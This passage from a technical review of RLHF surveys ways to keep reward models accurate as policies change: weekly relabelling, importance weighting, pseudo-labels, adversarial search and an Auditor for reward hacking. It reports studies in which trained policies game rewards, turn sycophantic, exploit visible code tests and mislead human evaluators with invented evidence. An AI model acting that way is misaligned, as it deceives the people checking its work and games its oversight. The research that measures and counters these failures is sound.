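| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Online labelling made no difference to style but seemed to help with summaries. The evidence for summaries is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not have the resources to repeat the training runs. In the same set of human evaluations, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels on Reddit posts beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. The paper's introduction also gives the Reddit figure as 71% instead of 64%.

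Ziegler and colleagues concluded that continuous labelling was not worth the trouble. A fault in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped the whole system, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

### Weekly batches for chat assistants

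Larger projects adopted the batched version. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. They wanted more labels on good responses because their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. Accuracy could fall because good responses are harder to tell apart, because the original data contained few of them, or because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. New labels mainly address the shortage of data.

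The weekly rounds produced 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, about 19%, and included no attempts to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the earlier data alone. The additional data could also explain that preference, so Bai and colleagues ran another comparison with the amount of data held fixed, which supported the same conclusion. They cautioned that their crowdworkers probably also improved during the project.

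Meta used the loop on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators supplied new comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million, and Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the newest policy's outputs, so the developers collected fresh comparisons before each round of tuning. They also set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch as test data, so that a reward model could be checked on both old and recent outputs. Accuracy was still rising as data accumulated, but the report does not compare fresh labels with the same number of labels on an early model's outputs.

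| Project | Comparisons | When labellers supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | 700 per task | Throughout training |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | Throughout training |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Up to 60,000 per task | Throughout training |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | 22,000 on RLHF policies | About five weekly rounds |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1.4 million | Weekly batches |

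The 2019 labellers chose the best of four responses rather than the better of two. The growth in label counts reflects the wider range of tasks as well as the number of rounds.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives another reason for large batches, which is that updating a language model takes too much compute to do after every comparison. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a version of the loop for open-source developers and notes that the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully public.

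More recent publications treat fresh labels as a continuing need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, says the two main challenges with preference data are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models still generalise unreliably to unfamiliar text, and they count maintenance after deployment among these models' costs.

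Users can also supply the feedback. *LLM-Auction* (2025) proposes a way to place advertisements in a language model's answers. Its training method deploys the current policy, updates the reward model from users' reactions, and then trains the policy again.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Labellers can judge only a small fraction of what a policy produces. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures such disagreement as

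p(1 − p),

where p is the fraction of reward models that prefer the first clip. The value is highest, at 0.25, when the ensemble splits evenly. If each of three models casts a single vote, the value can only be 0 or about 0.22, so it separates split votes from unanimous ones but cannot rank the split votes.

The benefits have been uneven. Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than random choice on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement, or choosing those with a predicted preference closest to 50%, beat random choice on the four-legged robot but not on two simpler tasks. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from either method on Reddit summaries.

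Selecting outputs by disagreement also misses the errors that relabelling is best placed to correct. In the response-length example, all the reward models overrate 160-token responses equally, so this method would never favour them, however common they became. A random sample would include them about as often as the policy produces them, so it makes sense to choose at least part of each batch at random.

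Developers can also label best-of-n samples, which resemble the outputs of a more optimised policy but require no policy training. Bai and colleagues collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons this way before their weekly rounds, mostly with n = 16.

### When the responses are too similar

A comparison provides information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. If a fraction q of the policy's responses have the feature, then a fraction 2q(1 − q) of random pairs have it in exactly one response. The number of informative pairs per 1,000 falls from 500 when q = 50% to about 20 when q = 99%. A policy whose responses almost all share a flaw therefore produces few comparisons that could correct it.

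Responses of similar quality also take more labels to rank. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and two responses differ by 1 point, 73% of labellers choose the better one. In a typical sample, about 18 labels are then enough to distinguish this rate from an even split at the 5% significance level. If the gap is 0.2 points, only 55% choose the better response, and it takes about 390 labels.

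Earlier results fit this. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between labellers to pairs of similar outputs. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers only 46%. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure.

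Developers can restore some contrast between the responses in a comparison by drawing them from different sources. Meta took the two responses from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of sampling. Ziegler and colleagues added comparisons that contained two responses from the original model and two from the current policy. In the example above, if 99% of one model's responses have the habit and 10% of another's do, about 89% of mixed pairs have it in exactly one response.

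### People or AI systems as labellers

Human labels cost more as the task becomes harder. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people up to three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, collecting 60,000 labels would cost between $90,000 and $180,000 and take up to 3,000 hours for each new policy.

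AI labels are cheaper and arrive almost immediately, so developers can refresh them far more often. *LIONs* (2024) tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model during optimisation. On chat benchmarks, one round with 10,000 fresh samples did about as well as offline training on 100,000 existing pairs. The fresh samples brought little benefit on tests of knowledge and core abilities.

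*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the opposite. An existing reward model scored 16 new responses at a time as the policy changed. The policy stayed within about 0.2 points of its starting level, while training on a fixed dataset labelled by the same reward model gained about 0.6 points and held the gain. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the policy exploits features that the reward model overvalues. This is plausible, but the comparison did not test it separately.

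The reward model in this experiment labelled fresh responses but learned nothing new. It was also subject to distribution shift, so its labels could be wrong in the same way as the scores in ordinary RLHF. On-policy relabelling corrects for the shift only if the labeller judges the new responses more accurately than the old reward model does. A person or a much stronger language model may do so. In simulations of the loop, the gold reward model does so by definition, so this problem does not appear.

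### When wrong answers persuade the labellers

People can also become worse judges as the policy changes. Wen and colleagues measured this with two policies of about 7 billion parameters, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. For each question, the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering and 10 students experienced in Python. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

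For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The table compares judgements of the same tasks before and after PPO. The last column shows how often people accepted an answer when both the original and the trained policy were wrong.

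| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the policy's answers more often after training, although its accuracy barely improved. They put in no less effort, using all the available time on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes when judging the trained policy's outputs than the original's.

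The trained policy supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a student tried.

When the researchers trained policies on actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore an important cause, and PPO alone does not explain the effect.

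These results are a warning for on-policy relabelling. People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model, a higher error rate than guessing would give. If developers used such judgements as the next round's labels, the new reward model would give high scores to many of the same errors, and more labels of this kind would make it more confident without correcting them. However, Wen and colleagues did not run a second round, and they collected judgements of single answers rather than preferences between two. They also tested only two kinds of task, under short time limits.

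AI judges can have the same weakness, as Rentschler and Roberts' mathematics experiment showed. Replacing people with language models makes it cheaper to label the policy's current outputs, but the labels can still be wrong.

Giving labellers more time or better tools may help. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Producing every label this way would be much more expensive. Researchers have also tried using language models to write critiques or test cases that help human evaluators. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

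## Correcting the reward model without new human labels

When the policy changes, the old preference labels still describe the responses they cover, but those responses no longer represent the policy's output. Importance weighting reweights the old labels. Other methods add new training pairs and use software to label which response is better. Both approaches avoid the cost of new human labelling, and their success depends on the source of the information that replaces it.

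### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let p be the distribution that produced the samples and q the one of interest. For any quantity f,

E_q[f] = Σ q(z)·f(z) = Σ p(z)·(q(z)/p(z))·f(z) = E_p[(q/p)·f].

The ratio q/p is the importance weight. An example that is three times as common under q as under p counts three times.

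For a reward model, each example z is a labelled pair and f is its loss. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻. If the prompts come from the same source as before and labellers judge a given pair as they did before, the first and last factors cancel in the ratio, which leaves

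w(x, y⁺, y⁻) = π(y⁺|x)·π(y⁻|x) / (π_SFT(y⁺|x)·π_SFT(y⁻|x)).

For example, suppose 20% of the SFT model's responses are lists and 60% of the current policy's are. A list then gets a weight of 3 and any other response gets 0.5. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights.

| Pair | Number in 1,000 SFT pairs | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | 40 | 9 | 360 |
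| One list | 320 | 1.5 | 480 |
| No lists | 640 | 0.25 | 160 |

The weighted numbers match what 1,000 pairs from the current policy would contain. But 40 pairs now carry 36% of the total weight, so a few odd labels among them can change the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how much information the weighting loses. Here it is 250, so the 1,000 reweighted pairs are about as informative as 250 new pairs from the current policy.

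### How large the weights become

Real weights vary far more because each is a product of probability ratios, one per token. If a pair contains 100 tokens and each is 5% more likely under the current policy than under the SFT model, the pair's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131. If each token is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006, so the first pair counts as much as about 22,000 pairs like the second.

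Researchers can limit this by flattening the weights, replacing each weight w with w^η for some η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the weight of 131 falls to about 11.5. Flattening introduces bias, because the weighted data no longer represent the current policy. In the list example, η = 0.5 makes lists 38% of the weighted dataset, between the SFT model's 20% and the policy's 60%.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves an error bound for the unflattened method. Let W be the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on a pair, and N the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the reweighted reward model on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

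4W·ℜ + W·C·√(2 log(2/δ) / N).

The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how well the available reward models could fit random noise in N examples, and it shrinks as N grows. With unlimited labels and a fixed W, the whole bound therefore goes to zero. Ordinary training on SFT pairs lacks this guarantee when the reward model is misspecified.

Both terms are proportional to W. The language-model experiments in the same work used about 278,000 pairs. With that many pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.5% of C when W = 1 and 68% of C when W = 131. Reducing it to 0.5% of C at the larger weight would take about 17,000 times as many pairs. The bound describes the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller, but it guarantees little at weights this large.

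### Responses that the SFT model never produced

The formula for the weights requires the SFT model to give a positive probability to any response the current policy can write. Language models always meet this condition, but a response can still be too rare to appear in the dataset.

Suppose the SFT model writes a certain kind of response once in 100 million times. The 278,000 pairs contain about 557,000 responses, so the chance that even one is of this kind is about 0.6%. If the current policy writes such responses half the time, each would need a weight of 50 million, but the dataset almost certainly contains none. The weighted average is correct only on average across many hypothetical datasets, a few of which contain such a response with that weight.

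In the earlier response-length example, the SFT responses have 40 to 80 tokens, and the fitted line adds 0.8 points for each extra token. If the policy's responses range from 60 to 100 tokens, reweighting can use only the old responses between 60 and 80, which lowers the slope to 0.6. Fresh labels across the policy's whole range would lower it to 0.4. Once all the policy's responses are longer than 80 tokens, there are no relevant labels left to reweight.

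Importance weighting thus uses the probability of each old response under the two policies to determine which old labels matter most now, without adding any judgements of quality. Developers need the SFT model's probability for every response in the dataset, so they can't apply the method to preference data from models whose probabilities they can't compute.

### Retraining in stages

In principle, developers should recompute the weights and retrain the reward model after every policy update. That would take far too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

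1. Train a reward model on the SFT pairs in the usual way.
2. Optimise the policy against it for k updates.
3. Calculate the weight of every stored pair under the new policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
5. Return to step 2 with the new reward model.

They call this off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). In each stage, the KL penalty measures distance from the policy that began the stage instead of from the SFT model. They reason that the retrained reward model should be accurate near the newer policy. Each stage also resets PPO's value function and the optimiser's internal state, since both come from training on the old reward.

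In a small test with unflattened weights, the policy chose points in a two-dimensional square. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too simple to represent the true reward everywhere. After three stages the policy was close to the best possible, while ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse.

### Results on summaries and chat

The language-model experiments used Gao and colleagues' simulation, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model that labelled the pairs without random errors. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering requests from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for chat assistants, in at most 106 tokens. The policies had between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters.

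The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. OCRM-2 retrains the reward model once and OCRM-3 twice. WPO is a version of DPO that weights each pair by the current policy's probabilities alone, which is the right correction only if the SFT model gives every response the same probability.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
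|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Pseudo-labels | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM-2 | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM-3 | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value function. Only the first column averages several runs, and the standard deviation across its three seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM-3.

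OCRM-3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat. Both methods trained on 300,000 generated summaries, so OCRM-3's gain on summaries did not come from longer policy training. The extra reward-model training raised the total time for a 1-billion-parameter policy from 549 to 653 minutes. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, PPO had a win rate of 57.0% and OCRM-3 had 70.4%.

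Further retraining brought smaller gains. In a single run, the win rate rose from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. Short stages performed worse than long ones, perhaps because the value function needs time to become accurate after each reset.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The language-model runs flattened the weights so strongly that little of the correction remained. They used η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 131 into about 1.005. They also replaced w with w / (0.9 + 0.1w) before flattening, which capped w at 10 and the final weight at about 1.0023. The weights could still shrink, but slowly, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy kept a weight of about 0.90.

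Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratios over the tokens of a 106-token response. An exact geometric average would need an exponent of about 0.009, so their correction was milder than a true average. Stronger weights brought no clear benefit, as the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a trend across four exponents between 0.001 and 0.03.

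Another experiment, with one seed, tested the other changes separately.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| OCRM-2 | 68.6% |
| OCRM-3 | 71.7% |

Changing the KL penalty alone gave 7.9 of the 9 points that OCRM-2 gained. The remaining gain of about one point is too small to interpret from one seed. Weakening PPO's original penalty also helped, but did not match OCRM.

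The remaining advantage of OCRM-3 could come from the weights or from replacing the reward model. Even with equal weights, a newly trained reward model may make different chance errors from the old one, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same errors. The published comparisons do not include retraining with equal weights, which would separate these effects. The results are stronger evidence for the staged procedure as a whole than for importance weighting, whose full form succeeded only in the two-dimensional problem.

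A 2026 follow-up leaves the reward model alone and changes the policy update. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a response's advantage A, its score minus the average for several responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction. If h is the response's feature vector and h̄ the average for the group, the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that flips the sign has size

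Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above average, but the first response's features are 2 units from the group's average and the second's are 10 units away. With ε = 0.2, the factors are 0.6 and −1, so training raises the probability of the first response less than usual and lowers that of the second. Like the distance penalties described earlier, this discounts the reward model's scores for unusual responses without adding evidence about their quality.

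Ono and colleagues tested the method in the gold-model simulation on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In most settings, it had a higher win rate than all the alternatives, which included AdvPO and an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. The method needs only the reward model's parameters and the policy's current responses, so developers can use it without the reward model's training data. They can also combine it with methods that modify or retrain the reward model.

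### Labels from the policy's own agreement

Another approach is to train the reward model on the policy's current outputs and generate the labels automatically. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first run ordinary RLHF. They then sample ten outputs per instruction from the resulting policy, retrain the reward model with them, and train a new policy starting from the SFT model.

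The better of the two versions creates pseudo-labels, which are preference labels that no person or stronger model has checked. A small language model groups the ten outputs by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, the method takes that group's highest-scoring output as the preferred response and a random output from outside the group as the rejected one. Otherwise it skips the instruction. Instructions with many possible good answers, such as writing a short biography, are often skipped.

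The new information is how often the policy's outputs give the same answer. This helps when the policy is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, but it fails when training has already made a mistake common. If seven of the ten outputs give the same wrong answer, the method labels that answer as preferred. The old reward model also chooses the best output within the group, so its preferences carry over into the new labels.

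Lang and colleagues compared the pseudo-labels with those of a simulated annotator and trained a policy with each kind of label.

| Source of labels | Agreement with annotator | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two of its outputs | 52% | 46.0% |
| Old reward model ranks two outputs | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all instructions | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, only if at least half agree | 59% | 50.2% |

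Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so even the best pseudo-labels are weak. The preferred outputs were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449, which could strengthen an existing preference for length.

Their other version adds unsupervised features. It treats two outputs for the same instruction as two views of the same thing and trains the reward model's internal features to keep what the outputs share and discard what differs. The human labels remain in the training data, so the model still has to distinguish good responses from bad ones. But the new loss term uses no information about quality, so it does not train the model to discard a habit that appears in every output.

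The experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and 10,000 preference pairs. On 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, the simulated win rate against an older OpenAI model was 46.8% for PPO, 49.1% with the unsupervised features and 50.2% with pseudo-labels. With human labels and human judges, the win rates were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%. The standard error of each win rate is just under 2 points, so the human comparison is weak evidence of an improvement.

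In the later OCRM experiments, pseudo-labels did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. On TL;DR with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the pseudo-label results varied by 9.7 points across seeds, far more than those of any other method. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the pseudo-label method because they found no public code, so differences in implementation may explain part of the result.

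Related methods take new labels from a model trained on the old preferences. In the basic procedure of *West-of-N* (2024), an existing preference model labels pairs from the policy, and a new reward model learns from these labels and the original ones. At every training step, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) divides the policy's responses into good and bad using the current reward model's scores, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model on the rest. Training on such labels can make the reward model's judgements more consistent on new text, but confident errors also become training labels.

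*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states. In one failed run, the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy apologised constantly. The policy's internal states differed clearly between overoptimised responses and others. These states are therefore a useful warning sign, but a change in them does not by itself show which response people would prefer.

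### Searching for overrated responses

Adversarial training looks for the reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. If R₁ is the model under attack and R₂ the second model, the attacker's reward is

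R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the average score of SFT responses to the same prompt.

If R₁ is below that average, the attacker receives a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains more from lowering R₂ than from raising R₁. They keep only responses for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high compared with SFT responses. They use each one as the rejected response in a new pair, with an above-average SFT response as the preferred one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat the process once.

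No one checks these labels. The new information comes from the second reward model and the assumption that an ordinary SFT response is better than one on which the two models disagree sharply. Human judges largely confirmed this assumption, agreeing that the attacker's response was worse in 100% of sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% for a 70-billion one and 79% for a 340-billion one. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation.

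Disagreement was informative only in extreme cases. In a simulation, the correlation between the attacker's measure of disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary SFT responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Bukharin and colleagues therefore use disagreement to find training examples and argue against subtracting it from every reward.

With human preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. In the simulation, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

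The search misses errors that both reward models make. In the earlier example of five reward models, the first two score response A at 2.0 and 1.8, response B at 6.0 and 0.8, and response C at 4.1 and 3.9. Only the first model overrates B, while all five overrate C. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is −16 for A, −2 for B and −34.9 for C. The attacker learns to write responses like B and avoid responses like C, even though C is also bad.

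*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general idea by combining several adversarial training methods. A language-model judge preferred policies trained on the resulting reward models, and these policies stayed closer to the original model per token. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one but produced better policies. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes more broadly that researchers should test reward models on responses generated during policy training, not only on fixed test sets.

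### Training a detector for reward hacking

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a classifier, the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. A second language model, the Hacker, learns to get high rewards without the Auditor detecting it, and the two train against each other. During ordinary policy training, the method then multiplies the reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a chosen power.

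This multiplication works as intended only if rewards are positive. If a suspicious response has a reward of −5 and a probability near zero, multiplying the two raises its reward to nearly zero. Since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary, developers have to set it carefully.

The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policies. Sycophancy is how often a policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem.

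| Training method | Sycophancy | Summary length, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with ensemble mean | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the limited effect of the two-model search to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. The Auditor had better evidence. Its examples of good responses were the human-preferred ones, which the researchers also checked against a separate measure of success for each task. Its examples of bad responses were those by the Hacker that met two conditions: the response scored well above the human-preferred one, and its features differed from the rejected response's in a different direction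 than the preferred response's did. This rule can find exploits that two reward models share, but it depends on the human preferences pointing in the right direction. Hidden tests can check that independently for code, but developers rarely have a comparable check for advice or open-ended writing.

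## The defences compared in one experiment

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round of relabelling to the next, so their experiment includes relabelling, ensembles and weight averaging in the same set-up. Most tests of a defence compare it with one fixed reward model.

### The design

The experiment used the gold-model simulation, with most settings taken from Coste and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. These models are very small for a 2025 study.

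In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and the gold model labelled pairs of its responses. A new reward model was trained on the labels, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps on other instructions. Each run had four rounds, and most configurations had eight random seeds. One run took about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours to score the outputs with the gold model.

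The researchers varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data for the reward model | Newest round only; a sample from all rounds; everything from all rounds |
| Reward used for PPO | Newest reward model; mean of all rounds' models; minimum of their scores; average of their weights |
| Starting point of the policy | SFT model; previous round's final policy; an interpolation between the two |

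Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. They then grouped the measurements from all seeds by KL divergence and averaged the gold scores in each group. The averages at high KL divergences therefore include only runs whose policies moved that far.

### Keeping the old labels

To compare the data options, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round and used only the newest reward model. By the fourth round, all three options did much better than a single round of RLHF. In the first round, the average gold score fell steeply and became negative beyond about 200 nats, while the later policies' scores stayed positive there. The steep fall matters more than the sign, because the zero point of a gold score is a convention.

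Keeping all the data did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone but worse than the full dataset. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample helped only a little. The amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mixture of rounds.

The configuration that used only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence for relabelling itself. Its first and fourth reward models were trained on the same number of pairs, but the fourth model's pairs came from a policy that had already been through RLHF, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement between those rounds. This configuration had only four seeds. The experiment also had no run with 4,000 labels on the SFT model's responses, so it does not show how four rounds of labelling compare with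 collecting the same number of labels at the start.

Additional data was probably unusually valuable because there were so few labels. One round had fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed to clearly beat chance in the simulation by Gao and colleagues. Old labels also likely helped because the policy was restarted each round. A restarted policy begins by writing text like the SFT model's, which is the kind of text the oldest labels cover.

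Keeping the labels from every round makes reward-model training longer. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total for each pass through the data, compared with 4,000 if they train on only the newest labels.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

Reward models from different rounds have learned from different responses, so they can disagree about errors that models with different seeds would share. The earlier response-length example shows how. When the policy moved 25 tokens per unit of slope, its average length went from 60 tokens to 80, 90 and 95. Four straight lines fitted at those lengths have slopes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and give these scores:

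| Length | True quality | Newest model | Mean of four | Minimum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −36 | −7 | −19 | −33 |
| 60 | −16 | −5 | −11 | −17 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| 160 | −36 | 5 | 26 | 5 |

At 40 tokens, the newest model's score is far too high, and the minimum corrects this by using the oldest model's score. At 160 tokens, the oldest model's score of 63 pulls up the mean, while the minimum is the newest model's score of 5. Even that is 41 points too high, because no round included labelled responses that long. The minimum works this well only because the four models share a zero point, which may not be true of reward models trained on comparisons.

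Combining the 70-million-parameter models helped little. All the options performed alike up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats, and beyond that the mean was not significantly better than the newest model alone. Weight averaging and the ensembles differed noticeably only at intermediate KL divergences. All the options improved greatly on the first round, but none matched a single reward model trained on all the data.

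With 160-million-parameter reward models, the mean and the minimum improved more than the other options, and by the fourth round both performed almost as well as keeping all the data. A developer who has the compute for larger reward models might therefore use an ensemble across rounds instead of retraining on a growing dataset, although PPO then has to run every model in the ensemble.

Ramé and colleagues had proposed updating a weight average as new data arrive, and Wolf and colleagues tested something close to this. The result of that test does not contradict the gains that *WARM* reported, because those gains came from models trained on the same pairs.

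### Where the policy starts

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round began with a high KL divergence and kept any undesirable behaviour it had learned. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies restarted from the SFT model with the same kind of sampled data improved every round.

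Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to low entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too alike. PPO then rarely samples a better response to reinforce, and pairs of near-identical responses make uninformative preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the same concern about the variety of the data and also reports training a new policy in each round.

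Interpolation averages the parameters of the SFT model and the last policy. Policies that started this way improved steadily on average, but they did not catch up with restarted policies within four rounds, and the most overoptimised seeds did not recover. Interpolation worked much better with the larger reward models, which probably did less damage in the early rounds.

Restarting also limits each policy, which must relearn everything from the SFT model and can move only as far as one round of PPO takes it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that interpolation might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

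### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide a small group of greatly overrated responses, which matter because the policy learns to produce more of them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so that two models differing only in scale and zero point would count as identical.

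If a and a′ are two proxy scores and b and b′ two gold scores, all drawn at random, then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

The function k measures how similar two scores are. Wolf and colleagues used a common choice, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same.

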